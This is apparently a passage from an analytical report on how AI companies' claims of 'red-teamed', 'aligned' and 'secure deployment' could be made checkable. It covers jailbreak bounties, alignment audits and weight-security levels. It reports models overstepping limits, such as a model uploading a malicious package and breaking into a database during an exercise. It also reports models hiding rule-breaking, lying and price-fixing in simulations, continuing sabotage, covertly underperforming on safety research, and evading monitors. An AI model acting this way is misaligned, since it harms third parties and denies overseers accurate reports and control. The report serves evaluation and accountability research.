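| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Some inconsistent blocking, no task completed |
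| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks, number of requests not given | No compliance with single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

This account is unusually full and includes results unfavorable to the company. Anthropic also sensibly chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once.

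According to the system card, participants spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. The card gives the total as "on the order of 1,000 hours", rather than the announcement's "over 1,000 hours", and Anthropic estimated it from the number of attempts. Participants had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits in the card, but someone who read only the announcement would probably assume that participants spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without restrictions.

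The private bounty did target Fable 5. By the rule above, 2,000 failed submissions would put the success rate below about 1 in 670, if they were independent and typical of real attacks. The public bounty looks even better, with two successes in 100,000 attempts. Yet the UK institute's team, testing the launch safeguards, needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that drew answers to harmful questions. These results are compatible, because the bounty rewarded completed tasks and the institute's first success was with single questions. But they show that a tiny success rate per attempt is weak evidence of what a skilled team can do in a day.

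The institute's jailbreak worked on questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the institute then extended it to parts of longer tasks. Anthropic wrote that outside organizations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning tasks in which the model acts step by step with software tools. It added that the institute had "made progress towards one". The qualification about long tasks makes the statement accurate, and it is reasonable because serious cyberattacks take many steps. Without it, the claim that no universal jailbreak had been found would at least have been open to dispute.

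The institute cautioned that its findings were interim and that the time it had needed did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts had earlier found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. That outcome is clearer because a fixed list of queries makes "universal" much easier to judge.

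Anthropic also came close to stating a threshold. It expected its classifiers "to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." An outsider could test this prediction if Anthropic had defined "hold up". If any useful answer to a harmful question counts as a failure, the institute refuted the prediction before the model's release, but if only a universal jailbreak for long tasks counts, the institute's short test did not refute it.

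Anthropic never claimed that no universal jailbreak existed, and it said complete prevention was probably impossible. Its public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, which tested an earlier generation of classifiers, ended with a universal jailbreak. The 2026 results are good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards made attacks harder. The automated attacker completed 57 percent of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards and 5 percent on Fable 5.

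### Disputes after the release

Three days after the launch, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that an outside security researcher had got past Fable 5's filters within 48 hours. The same day, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

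The debate that followed was mostly about how serious the Amazon bypass was. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic at first described it as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 when the government lifted the controls, sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones, and puts all those reported so far in the minor class. Its main evidence is that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. That is a good argument about the danger, but the technique was still a bypass, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99 percent of cases.

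As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It was also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale would help most if the companies agreed on it before the next dispute and let someone outside the companies apply it. For now, researchers can submit jailbreaks through a public program, but Anthropic reviews them.

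Outside testing of this kind is also voluntary. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK institute. A reader who sees "red-teamed" on two successive models from one company can't assume the same people tested both.

### Attack success rates

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 percent of its tasks on Fable 5, and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. These figures don't show which model is safer, because the companies used different tasks and attacks, and one counted completed tasks while the other counted refusals. Each company's comparison with its own earlier models is more informative.

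Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published research. One study reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 percent of requests, compared with 31 percent for an established rival. But the study gave the new method 392 tries at each request and scored the rival on a single output. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap could come largely from the difference in the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, they reached 83 percent, close to the 88 percent that another study had reported for its best jailbreak.

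The judge can also distort a comparison. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In one example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 46 percent and 60 percent, because the mix of missed successes and failures counted as successes differs between the two systems. On the second system, the judge must therefore count 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of failures as successes.

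Some test sets also contain requests that are not harmful. In a set of 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such harmless requests gets a worse safety score.

These objections apply only to red teaming as measurement, since one convincing example is enough to prove that a dangerous behavior exists.

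### Security theater

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined six exercises from the early years of chatbots and found little agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. The organizers of only three exercises released examples of the harmful behavior they found. When organizers limited testers' time, some kept returning to the kind of failure that was easiest to produce, so harder attacks could go untested.

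*Security practices in AI development* (2025) links the charge to how adjustable red teaming is. Testers can define the threat in very different ways, so a company can point to some red teaming no matter what the public is worried about.

Feffer and colleagues themselves acknowledged that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. They cite a survey of people at leading AI labs in which 98 percent agreed that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends red teaming as a small part of a fuller set of tools, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) grants that it is not a complete solution but favors exercises open to the public.

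The Fable 5 card is a better reply than any of these. It gives much of the information that Feffer and colleagues wanted from every red team, such as which version the team attacked, which safeguards were on and what resources the team had. It also reports a government team's success against the company's own product. The charge of theater still applies to the bare word "red-teamed", which gives readers none of that information.

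### The ISO standard in preparation

An international standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, may eventually settle some of the vocabulary. It will offer guidance on red teaming for all types of AI systems. The Serbian standards body's web page for the project, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, says it covers definitions, how to choose objectives and attack vectors, how to plan and carry out the work, and how to document and report findings. The project began on April 15, 2025. In late August 2026, the German standards body's entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage of development.

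The standard is unlikely to say how much testing is enough. Part 8 of the same series covers quality tests for text-based AI systems and draws on Part 7 for red teaming. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the notice of the Part 8 proposal from the British standards body BSI, rules out specific quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. A company could follow both documents and still have to choose its own threshold.

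### A checkable version of "red-teamed"

Anthropic had already published nearly everything it needed for a precise statement about its testing. It could have written:

> By June 5, 2026, participants in a public bounty had made about 100,000 attempts, over roughly 1,000 hours, to get Claude Opus 4.8 to complete offensive cyber tasks. The model's safeguards were similar to Fable 5's, and participants had no API access. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single task, and none that worked on most tasks. The UK AI Security Institute attacked Fable 5's own safeguards for a little over two days. It got answers to harmful questions within hours but had not reliably completed a long task by the time we released the model.

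An auditor with the logs could check the part about the bounty, and the institute could confirm or dispute the part about its own work. The statement would still need the number of tasks and the rule for judging success. It makes no promise about future attackers, so a claim of resistance has to be separate. With invented numbers, it might read:

> Five professional red-teamers with full API access and five working days will not find a single method that gets Fable 5, as we serve it on June 9, to complete more than half of our 40 test tasks. Two outside engineers decide whether a task is complete. Any accredited team may obtain the tasks in confidence, try this without losing its account, and publish the verdict.

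A team that succeeded on the fourth day would refute this claim, but one that succeeded on the ninth would not. The claim also lets the 3/*n* reasoning count teams instead of attempts. This is more suitable because one team's attempts depend on each other, while teams that don't share notes are closer to independent trials. Under the exact formula, one team's failure leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the share of similar teams that would succeed, and ten failures lower it only to about 26 percent.

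## "Aligned": from a property of a model to a score on an audit

Red teaming mostly tests what attackers can make a model do, whereas alignment concerns how the model uses the instructions, tools and freedom that people give it. A model that resists every jailbreak could still delete a customer's files because that was the quickest way to finish a job.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

In the plainest sense, an aligned model follows its users' instructions. Companies also call a model aligned if it acts on values its developer has written down, such as those in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Many safety researchers use the word for a model with no harmful aims of its own.

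A model can follow instructions perfectly and still violate its developer's values. To measure how much harm a model could do, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version with less training in refusing harmful requests. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, the ordinary version refused to run a simulated social media campaign to inflame divisions between groups, while the helpful-only version ran it and scored a median of 26 out of 32 points.

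A model can also disobey without any sign that it has its own goal. In an internal Anthropic trial, a near-final version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain kind of command. While still trying to do the user's task, it argued in its written reasoning that the rule could not be meant literally, used the command anyway, and did not tell the user.

An incident with Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In a security exercise, the model had to find secret information in what its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's later assessment of this and three similar incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to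 get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 was therefore doing what it had been told, but nobody at Anthropic would say it was acting on the constitution.

Anthropic's main measure of alignment, "misaligned behavior", counts both helping people with misuse and taking undesirable actions on the model's own initiative. A model could therefore improve its score just by refusing more harmful requests, even if it took as many undesirable actions on its own initiative as before.

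### The claims in 2026 releases

Anthropic called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit." The last five words limit the claim to one test, and quoting the sentence without them makes the claim much larger. To support it, Anthropic said Opus 5 had outscored Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In June, however, Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 slightly behind an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Opus 5 may well outscore Mythos Preview too, but Anthropic needs that comparison to support "to date."

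Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 did, so a customer who mainly wants an obedient model might call Mythos 5 more aligned.

The June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also claims that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers." *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that OpenAI's two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

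OpenAI's mixed results are more informative than a single ranking would be, and Google clearly limits its claim to its tests. But each company mainly used its own tests, so these statements cannot show which company has the most aligned model.

### How the audit works

The audit starts from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave, and routine work. In 163 of them, the model continues a real session from inside Anthropic that offered a good chance to undermine the company or its safety research.

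An AI model called the investigator turns each description into a test. It can play the user, write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, and insert earlier replies as if the tested model had written them. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else. Some sessions use real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's own code. For Opus 5, the investigators were a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model.

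Each scenario runs twice, for a total of about 3,200 sessions per model. Mythos 5, the judge, then scores every session from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions, ranging from help with fraud to condescension. The published score for each dimension is the average over all sessions.

These averages are hard to interpret on their own. The judge scores even a conversation about personal finance for help with nuclear weapons, so a low average on weapons partly reflects how few scenarios involve them. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

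An average can hide rare but severe misbehavior, even when it is used to compare models. Suppose a model scores 1 for misaligned behavior in 3,197 sessions and 10 in another three. Its average is 1.008. A model that scores 2 in one session out of every 20 and 1 in the rest averages 1.05, so it ranks as less aligned, though it never did anything serious.

Anthropic gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each average, to allow for chance differences between sessions. If the calculation treats all 3,200 sessions as independent, the interval is probably too narrow, because two sessions based on the same scenario tend to have similar results. At the extreme, if both always got the same score, there would be only 1,600 independent results and the interval should be about 41 percent wider.

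The interval also leaves out any error that affects all sessions, such as a gap in the list of scenarios. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that its tests had never included a security exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

The judge could also introduce shared error. Mythos 5 scored its own sessions as well as those of Opus 5. Any bias toward itself would have hurt Opus 5, so the ranking of these two is, if anything, more credible. A blind spot common to all Claude models is more worrying. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors missed it because they concluded from the reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. A judge that reads the same kind of reasoning could make the same mistake.

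### What an outsider could rerun

Outsiders can't repeat this audit without Anthropic's scenarios, internal code, staff sessions and helpful-only models. They can run Petri, a smaller open-source audit that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains.

The June claim about other developers' models is based on Petri. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute tested each model on 173 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as investigators. Those two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results, so the ranking did not depend on a single company's model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all of the six measures, which included deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

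This is decent evidence about those six measures. But Petri simulates every user and tool, which Anthropic notes makes realistic situations especially hard to create. Most outsiders also have no access to Mythos 5. They can test Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. But in a separate set of misuse tests, those safeguards passed requests to an Opus model in over half the conversations.

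Safeguards can make a product score worse than the model inside it. When Anthropic audited Opus 5 with its safeguards on, some results were slightly worse because the less aligned Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. Anthropic believes the whole system is still safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. That is plausible, but it means the more aligned option is not always safer.

Repeated tests can also give different figures for the same model. The UK institute reported that Opus 4.8 partly refused to help with safety research in 15.5 percent of cases in its June results and 9.4 percent in its July results.

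### Tests that ranked the models differently

Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the competitive version, it tells each model to earn more than its rivals and warns that only the most profitable will keep operating. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Fable 5 a partial step back in alignment from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five competitive runs, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. These results do not fit well with Petri's ranking of Claude models above their competitors.

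The samples are small. In another set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a one-in-ten chance of a gap at least this large if the models are equally likely to collude. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

The UK institute instead gave models the record of a research session in which they had supposedly already begun to sabotage AI safety work, and let them continue. Mythos 5 kept up the sabotage much more often than earlier models.

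| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit, June 2026 | About level with Mythos 5 | Slightly better than Mythos 5 | About level with Opus 4.8 |
| UK institute, share of runs that continued the sabotage | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Vending-Bench | Price-fixing only | Price-fixing, lies about refunds, control of a rival's prices | Price-fixing, lies to a supplier, a plan to control a rival's prices |

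The Vending-Bench entries for the two older models come from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. The three results can all be accurate because Anthropic's audit averages over many situations, while the other two tests put a model under one kind of pressure. A model can do well on average but badly under that pressure. To its credit, Anthropic published both outside testers' unfavorable findings about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its card.

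Opus 5 did much better in the institute's test, continuing the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples. In Andon Labs' simulation, however, it made a record profit, as instructed, while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The real incidents are stronger evidence than any simulated business. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It then simulated the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials and Opus 5 in about 30 percent. These figures support the claim that Opus 5 is better aligned than Mythos 5, but they also show that the "most aligned model to date" can still often cause serious harm. Anthropic cautions that Opus 5 acted this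 way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic (2026) also searched for serious misalignment in simulations with models from six developers. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic considers it an unsolved problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

### "Very low" and "low"

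Anthropic also sums up its evidence in a risk rating. In August 2026, it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The incidents it had disclosed on July 30 may have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from the ratings alone.

Anthropic had not used the words consistently before that. In the summary of the June card, it called alignment risk "low". In July, it said its assessment had not changed since June, but it called the risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Someone who read only the summaries would have thought the risk fell in July and rose again in August.

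The July card defines the risk as that of "significantly harmful outcomes that are substantially enabled by misaligned actions". This definition of the property is usable, but it gives no probability or time period. Suppose "very low" meant a chance below 1 in 1,000 per year and "low" a chance below 1 in 100. Even at those limits, the probability of a year without a catastrophe would be 99.9 percent and 99 percent respectively, so such a year would hardly help to decide between them.

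The two ratings therefore have to be distinguished by smaller, more frequent events. Anthropic already has candidates. In July, for example, it reported that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. It could state in advance what rate of such attempts, or how serious a single incident, would raise the rating to "low". Auditors with access to the logs could then show that a rating was wrong by the company's own rule. The rule would be partly arbitrary, as is choosing between two undefined words.

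### Models that recognize tests

A test gives a misleading result if the model detects the test and behaves differently because of it. The UK institute showed Opus 5 records in pairs and asked it to tell the one from real use from its artificial copy. Opus 5 was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for guessing.

Models can recognize a test more easily when asked than they can notice one unprompted. In the institute's tests of safety research, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8 percent of the time. But models may suspect a test without mentioning it. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good results reflect how models behave in real use.

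Anthropic found examples of a model being aware of tests without saying so, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases. In an expense-auditing task that mentioned no grading, Opus 5 noticed that it was about to count a charge twice. It said in its written reasoning that it would point out the overlap, but the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care". Its final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. Anthropic still thinks it unlikely that awareness of tests significantly undermined its conclusions about Opus 5, partly because its audit of the model uses real code and real sessions.

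Models also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation, and continued its attack. This weakens the defense that Fable 5 knew the business was not real when it fixed prices, because bad behavior in a simulation matters more if a model can convince itself that real events are simulated. Anthropic treats the excuses in both cases as reasoning biased toward justifying what the model is already doing.

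### Hidden objectives

Tests may not be able to confirm that a model has no harmful aims of its own, because a hidden aim may leave no trace in them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore argues that more tests of the same kind would not help.

A clean test record is still some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before testing there is a 90 percent chance that the model has no hidden objective, a 5 percent chance that it has one and hides it badly, and a 5 percent chance that it has one and hides it so well that tests cannot detect it. The tests expose a badly hidden objective four times out of five. After a clean result, the total probability of a hidden objective falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. Most of that is the probability of an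 undetectable one, which is now 0.05 / (0.90 + 0.01 + 0.05), or 5.2 percent.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. They accept behavioral tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or proof that a model has some capability. They object that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence about hidden objectives, while outside testers mostly see only what a model does.

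Testers can measure how well a model acts in secret, but a low score doesn't rule out a hidden objective. When Anthropic instructed Opus 5 to complete harmful side tasks without arousing a monitor's suspicion, the model succeeded in roughly 4 to 5 percent of attempts in one set of tests and under 1 percent in another. If these figures reflect its real ability, Opus 5 would struggle to sabotage work secretly under supervision. But a model could pass an audit without that skill by recognizing the test and behaving well until it was over.

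### Worse work on safety research

Some concealed behavior shows up in tests if researchers make the right comparison. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other, and did not disclose that its safety work was worse. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

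A single poor result would have looked like an ordinary failure, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. It became visible only when OpenAI compared many matched tasks. The method can reveal a difference that researchers think to look for, but a clean result provides no evidence about comparisons that nobody has made.

The study also shows how the meanings of "aligned" can conflict. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right, so the clearest failure was the concealment. The gap had grown during training, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

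### Evidence from inside the model

The most promising way to check a model for hidden objectives is to examine its internal computations. Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment in which teams tried to discover the objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the same data. In another study, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

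That is impressive in an experiment but less useful if deception is rare. Suppose 100 responses in a million are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. Reviewers could still use it to decide which responses to examine first, but they could not rely on it alone to tell whether a model was lying.

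Outside testers usually lack the access these methods need, and researchers do not fully trust the methods. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are too immature to close the gap alone, and propose adding them to existing voluntary testing agreements. Anthropic's experience supports that caution. In its review of Opus 5, Anthropic used the tool that produces phrases on an early version of the model, not the released one. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had the full transcript and complete access to the model, but its internal evidence only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

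On July 30, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on Claude's own statements. If the developer can misjudge what its model believed in one case it studied closely, a general claim that the model has no hidden aims calls for a good deal of caution.

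### A checkable version of "aligned"

No single test covers all three meanings, so a company would do better to make separate claims. For following instructions, it could choose a particular constraint and a threshold. With invented numbers, Anthropic might write:

> When users tell Opus 5 to ask before deleting data, it deletes data without asking in fewer than 1 percent of coding sessions. This applies to the version we serve on July 24, with its normal safeguards. An outside evaluator writes 1,000 test sessions and keeps them secret until the test. Two engineers who do not work for us judge the results. Any accredited evaluator may write new sessions of the same kind, repeat the test and publish the outcome.

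Twenty unauthorized deletions in 1,000 sessions would refute this claim, because the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. The company could make similar claims about values in its constitution, such as not lying to customers when a lie would raise profits.

For hidden aims, the company can report only a search, but it can also report how well the search works:

> We looked for aims that nobody had given Opus 5 and found none. To test our method, an outside team trained hidden aims into 20 copies of the model and mixed them with 20 unaltered copies. Our auditors did not know which were which. They identified 18 of the altered copies and wrongly suspected one of the unaltered ones. The outside team holds the records and may publish them.

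With these error rates, the method would miss a hidden aim 10 percent of the time and correctly clear a model without one 95 percent of the time, so a clean result would divide the odds of a hidden aim by about 9.5. That figure assumes that an aim that arose by accident in training would be as easy to find as one that researchers had planted. Researchers cannot check this assumption until they find an accidental aim.

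## "Secure deployment": secure against whom, and which part

A well-aligned model can still do damage if a thief runs a copy of it without its safeguards, or if a stranger slips it instructions while it works for someone else. Companies respond to these risks by saying that they deploy their models securely. But a system can only be secure against particular attackers with particular goals, and this claim doesn't specify the attackers or their goals.

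### Four things that can go wrong

Suppose a company announces that it has deployed Model X securely. The next month, a criminal group copies the model's weights from a data center. A customer gets past the filters and has the model write ransomware. Hidden text on a web page that the model is reading for a user causes the model to send that user's files to a stranger. During a test, the model gets out of the isolated computer it was running on.

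A reader could take any of these events as proof that the deployment was insecure. Each time, the company could reply that it had meant security against one of the others.

The attacker differs in each case. Weights are stolen by outsiders or employees who break into the company's own systems. Misuse comes from customers with ordinary accounts, so a company that claims to resist it is claiming to resist jailbreaks, and usually supports that claim with red teaming. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions that turn the model against a user who has done nothing wrong. When containment fails, the attacker is the model itself, as when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

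A well-guarded data center doesn't stop a customer from using the model to write ransomware. The categories overlap a little, though. RAND (2024), a US research organization, counts distillation as a form of theft in its study of how to protect model weights. In distillation, an attacker trains a new model to mimic an existing model's answers, which requires only a customer account and a lot of questions.

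### What companies mean by it

Anthropic and Google both distinguish "security" from "deployment". In a May 2025 post about stricter protections for its models, Anthropic wrote that "deployment measures target specific categories of misuse", while "security controls aim to prevent the theft of model weights". The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives the same two aims. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), deployment measures mostly counter misuse, and security measures are meant to prevent the "exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights". Someone who can modify the weights may be able to remove safeguards that the company trained into the model.

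"Secure deployment" therefore takes one word from each half of these frameworks. Even a reader who knows them can't tell whether the phrase means protection against theft, misuse, or both. Theft is at least a common concern, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found model weight security in 11 published policies.

The frameworks also have gaps. Anthropic's deployment measures focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a customer's use of a protected model for fraud would not show that the measures had failed. Prompt injection fits neither "security" nor "deployment" well, because nobody steals the weights and the user is the victim. Companies do test for it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt injection among the risks covered in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1. But a reader has to look for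 those results in the card, because the definitions of "security" and "deployment" do not commit companies to providing them.

Google briefly mentions containment, saying its security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". That covers a model that copies its own weights to another computer. It does not obviously cover an incident like the one with Mythos 5, in which the model did damage without copying its weights elsewhere.

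### RAND's five security levels

A claim that the weights are secure becomes falsifiable once the company says which attackers they are secure against. A company could use RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to do this. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines each level by the class it should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions.

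| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals taking an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an employee with sensitive access | Up to $1 million |
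| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their routine work | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources such as intercepted communications | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion |

If a company claims SL3 and ten criminals with $1 million copy the weights, the theft is strong evidence against the claim. The same theft by a foreign intelligence agency that made it a top priority would not refute the claim.

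After a real theft, however, nobody may know which class of attacker was responsible, and the company has an obvious reason to blame a state. RAND defines the classes by resources and uses names such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples, so identifying the class would require evidence of what resources the attackers used. The theft might also go unnoticed. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence of security.

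A planned test avoids the attribution problem because the company sets the number of testers, their budget and their starting access. This works reasonably well up to SL3. But a hired team can't simulate an SL4 attacker, because it can't legally intercept communications and probably has no large stock of unpublished software flaws. Matching a state's budget would not help much, because states reuse tools they have already paid for. A claim of SL4 security is falsifiable, but probably only a government could test it by attacking the system.

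RAND also gives no figure for "most" when it says an SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading cyber powers. Suppose a company faces five such operations in a year, each independent and equally likely to succeed. If its defenses stop 90 percent of operations, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of getting through the year without a theft. If they stop 60 percent, which is still most, the chance is about 8 percent, so a company could meet the definition and still expect to lose its weights.

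SL5 is even vaguer. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so a successful theft would not prove that the claim had been implausible. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for it.

RAND lists both attackers and security measures for each level. The measures include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A company that says "we meet SL4" could therefore mean that it has put the measures in place or that the attackers would fail, and one does not guarantee the other. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how well security measures would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the lists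 as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

A company that states a security level also has to say what the level covers. The 2024 levels cover only weights, and Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors extend them to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Insights are much harder to protect than weights because an engineer can give one away in a conversation. According to the report, a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. If that company said only that it was "at level 4", readers would wrongly think its insights were protected at that level too.

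### How company standards map onto the levels

Google refers directly to RAND's levels but says it adopts their goals and principles, not the specific measures. For models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing.

Those are largely the attackers that define SL3. Google says that the extra measures at level 2+ address the risk, but not that a system at that level would stop these attackers. If a crime syndicate stole the weights of such a model, Google could say it had never claimed SL3, and critics could point out that it had named this kind of attacker. Google needs to state what the measures added by the "+" should achieve.

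Google recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI development, and level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams. But the framework lets Google go ahead with a model at a lower level if it "otherwise" judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies do for similar models. One sensible argument for this exception is that guarding one model closely achieves little if thieves can get an equally capable one elsewhere. But the exception also means that securing a model below the recommended level does not show that Google broke its framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes level 2+ but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

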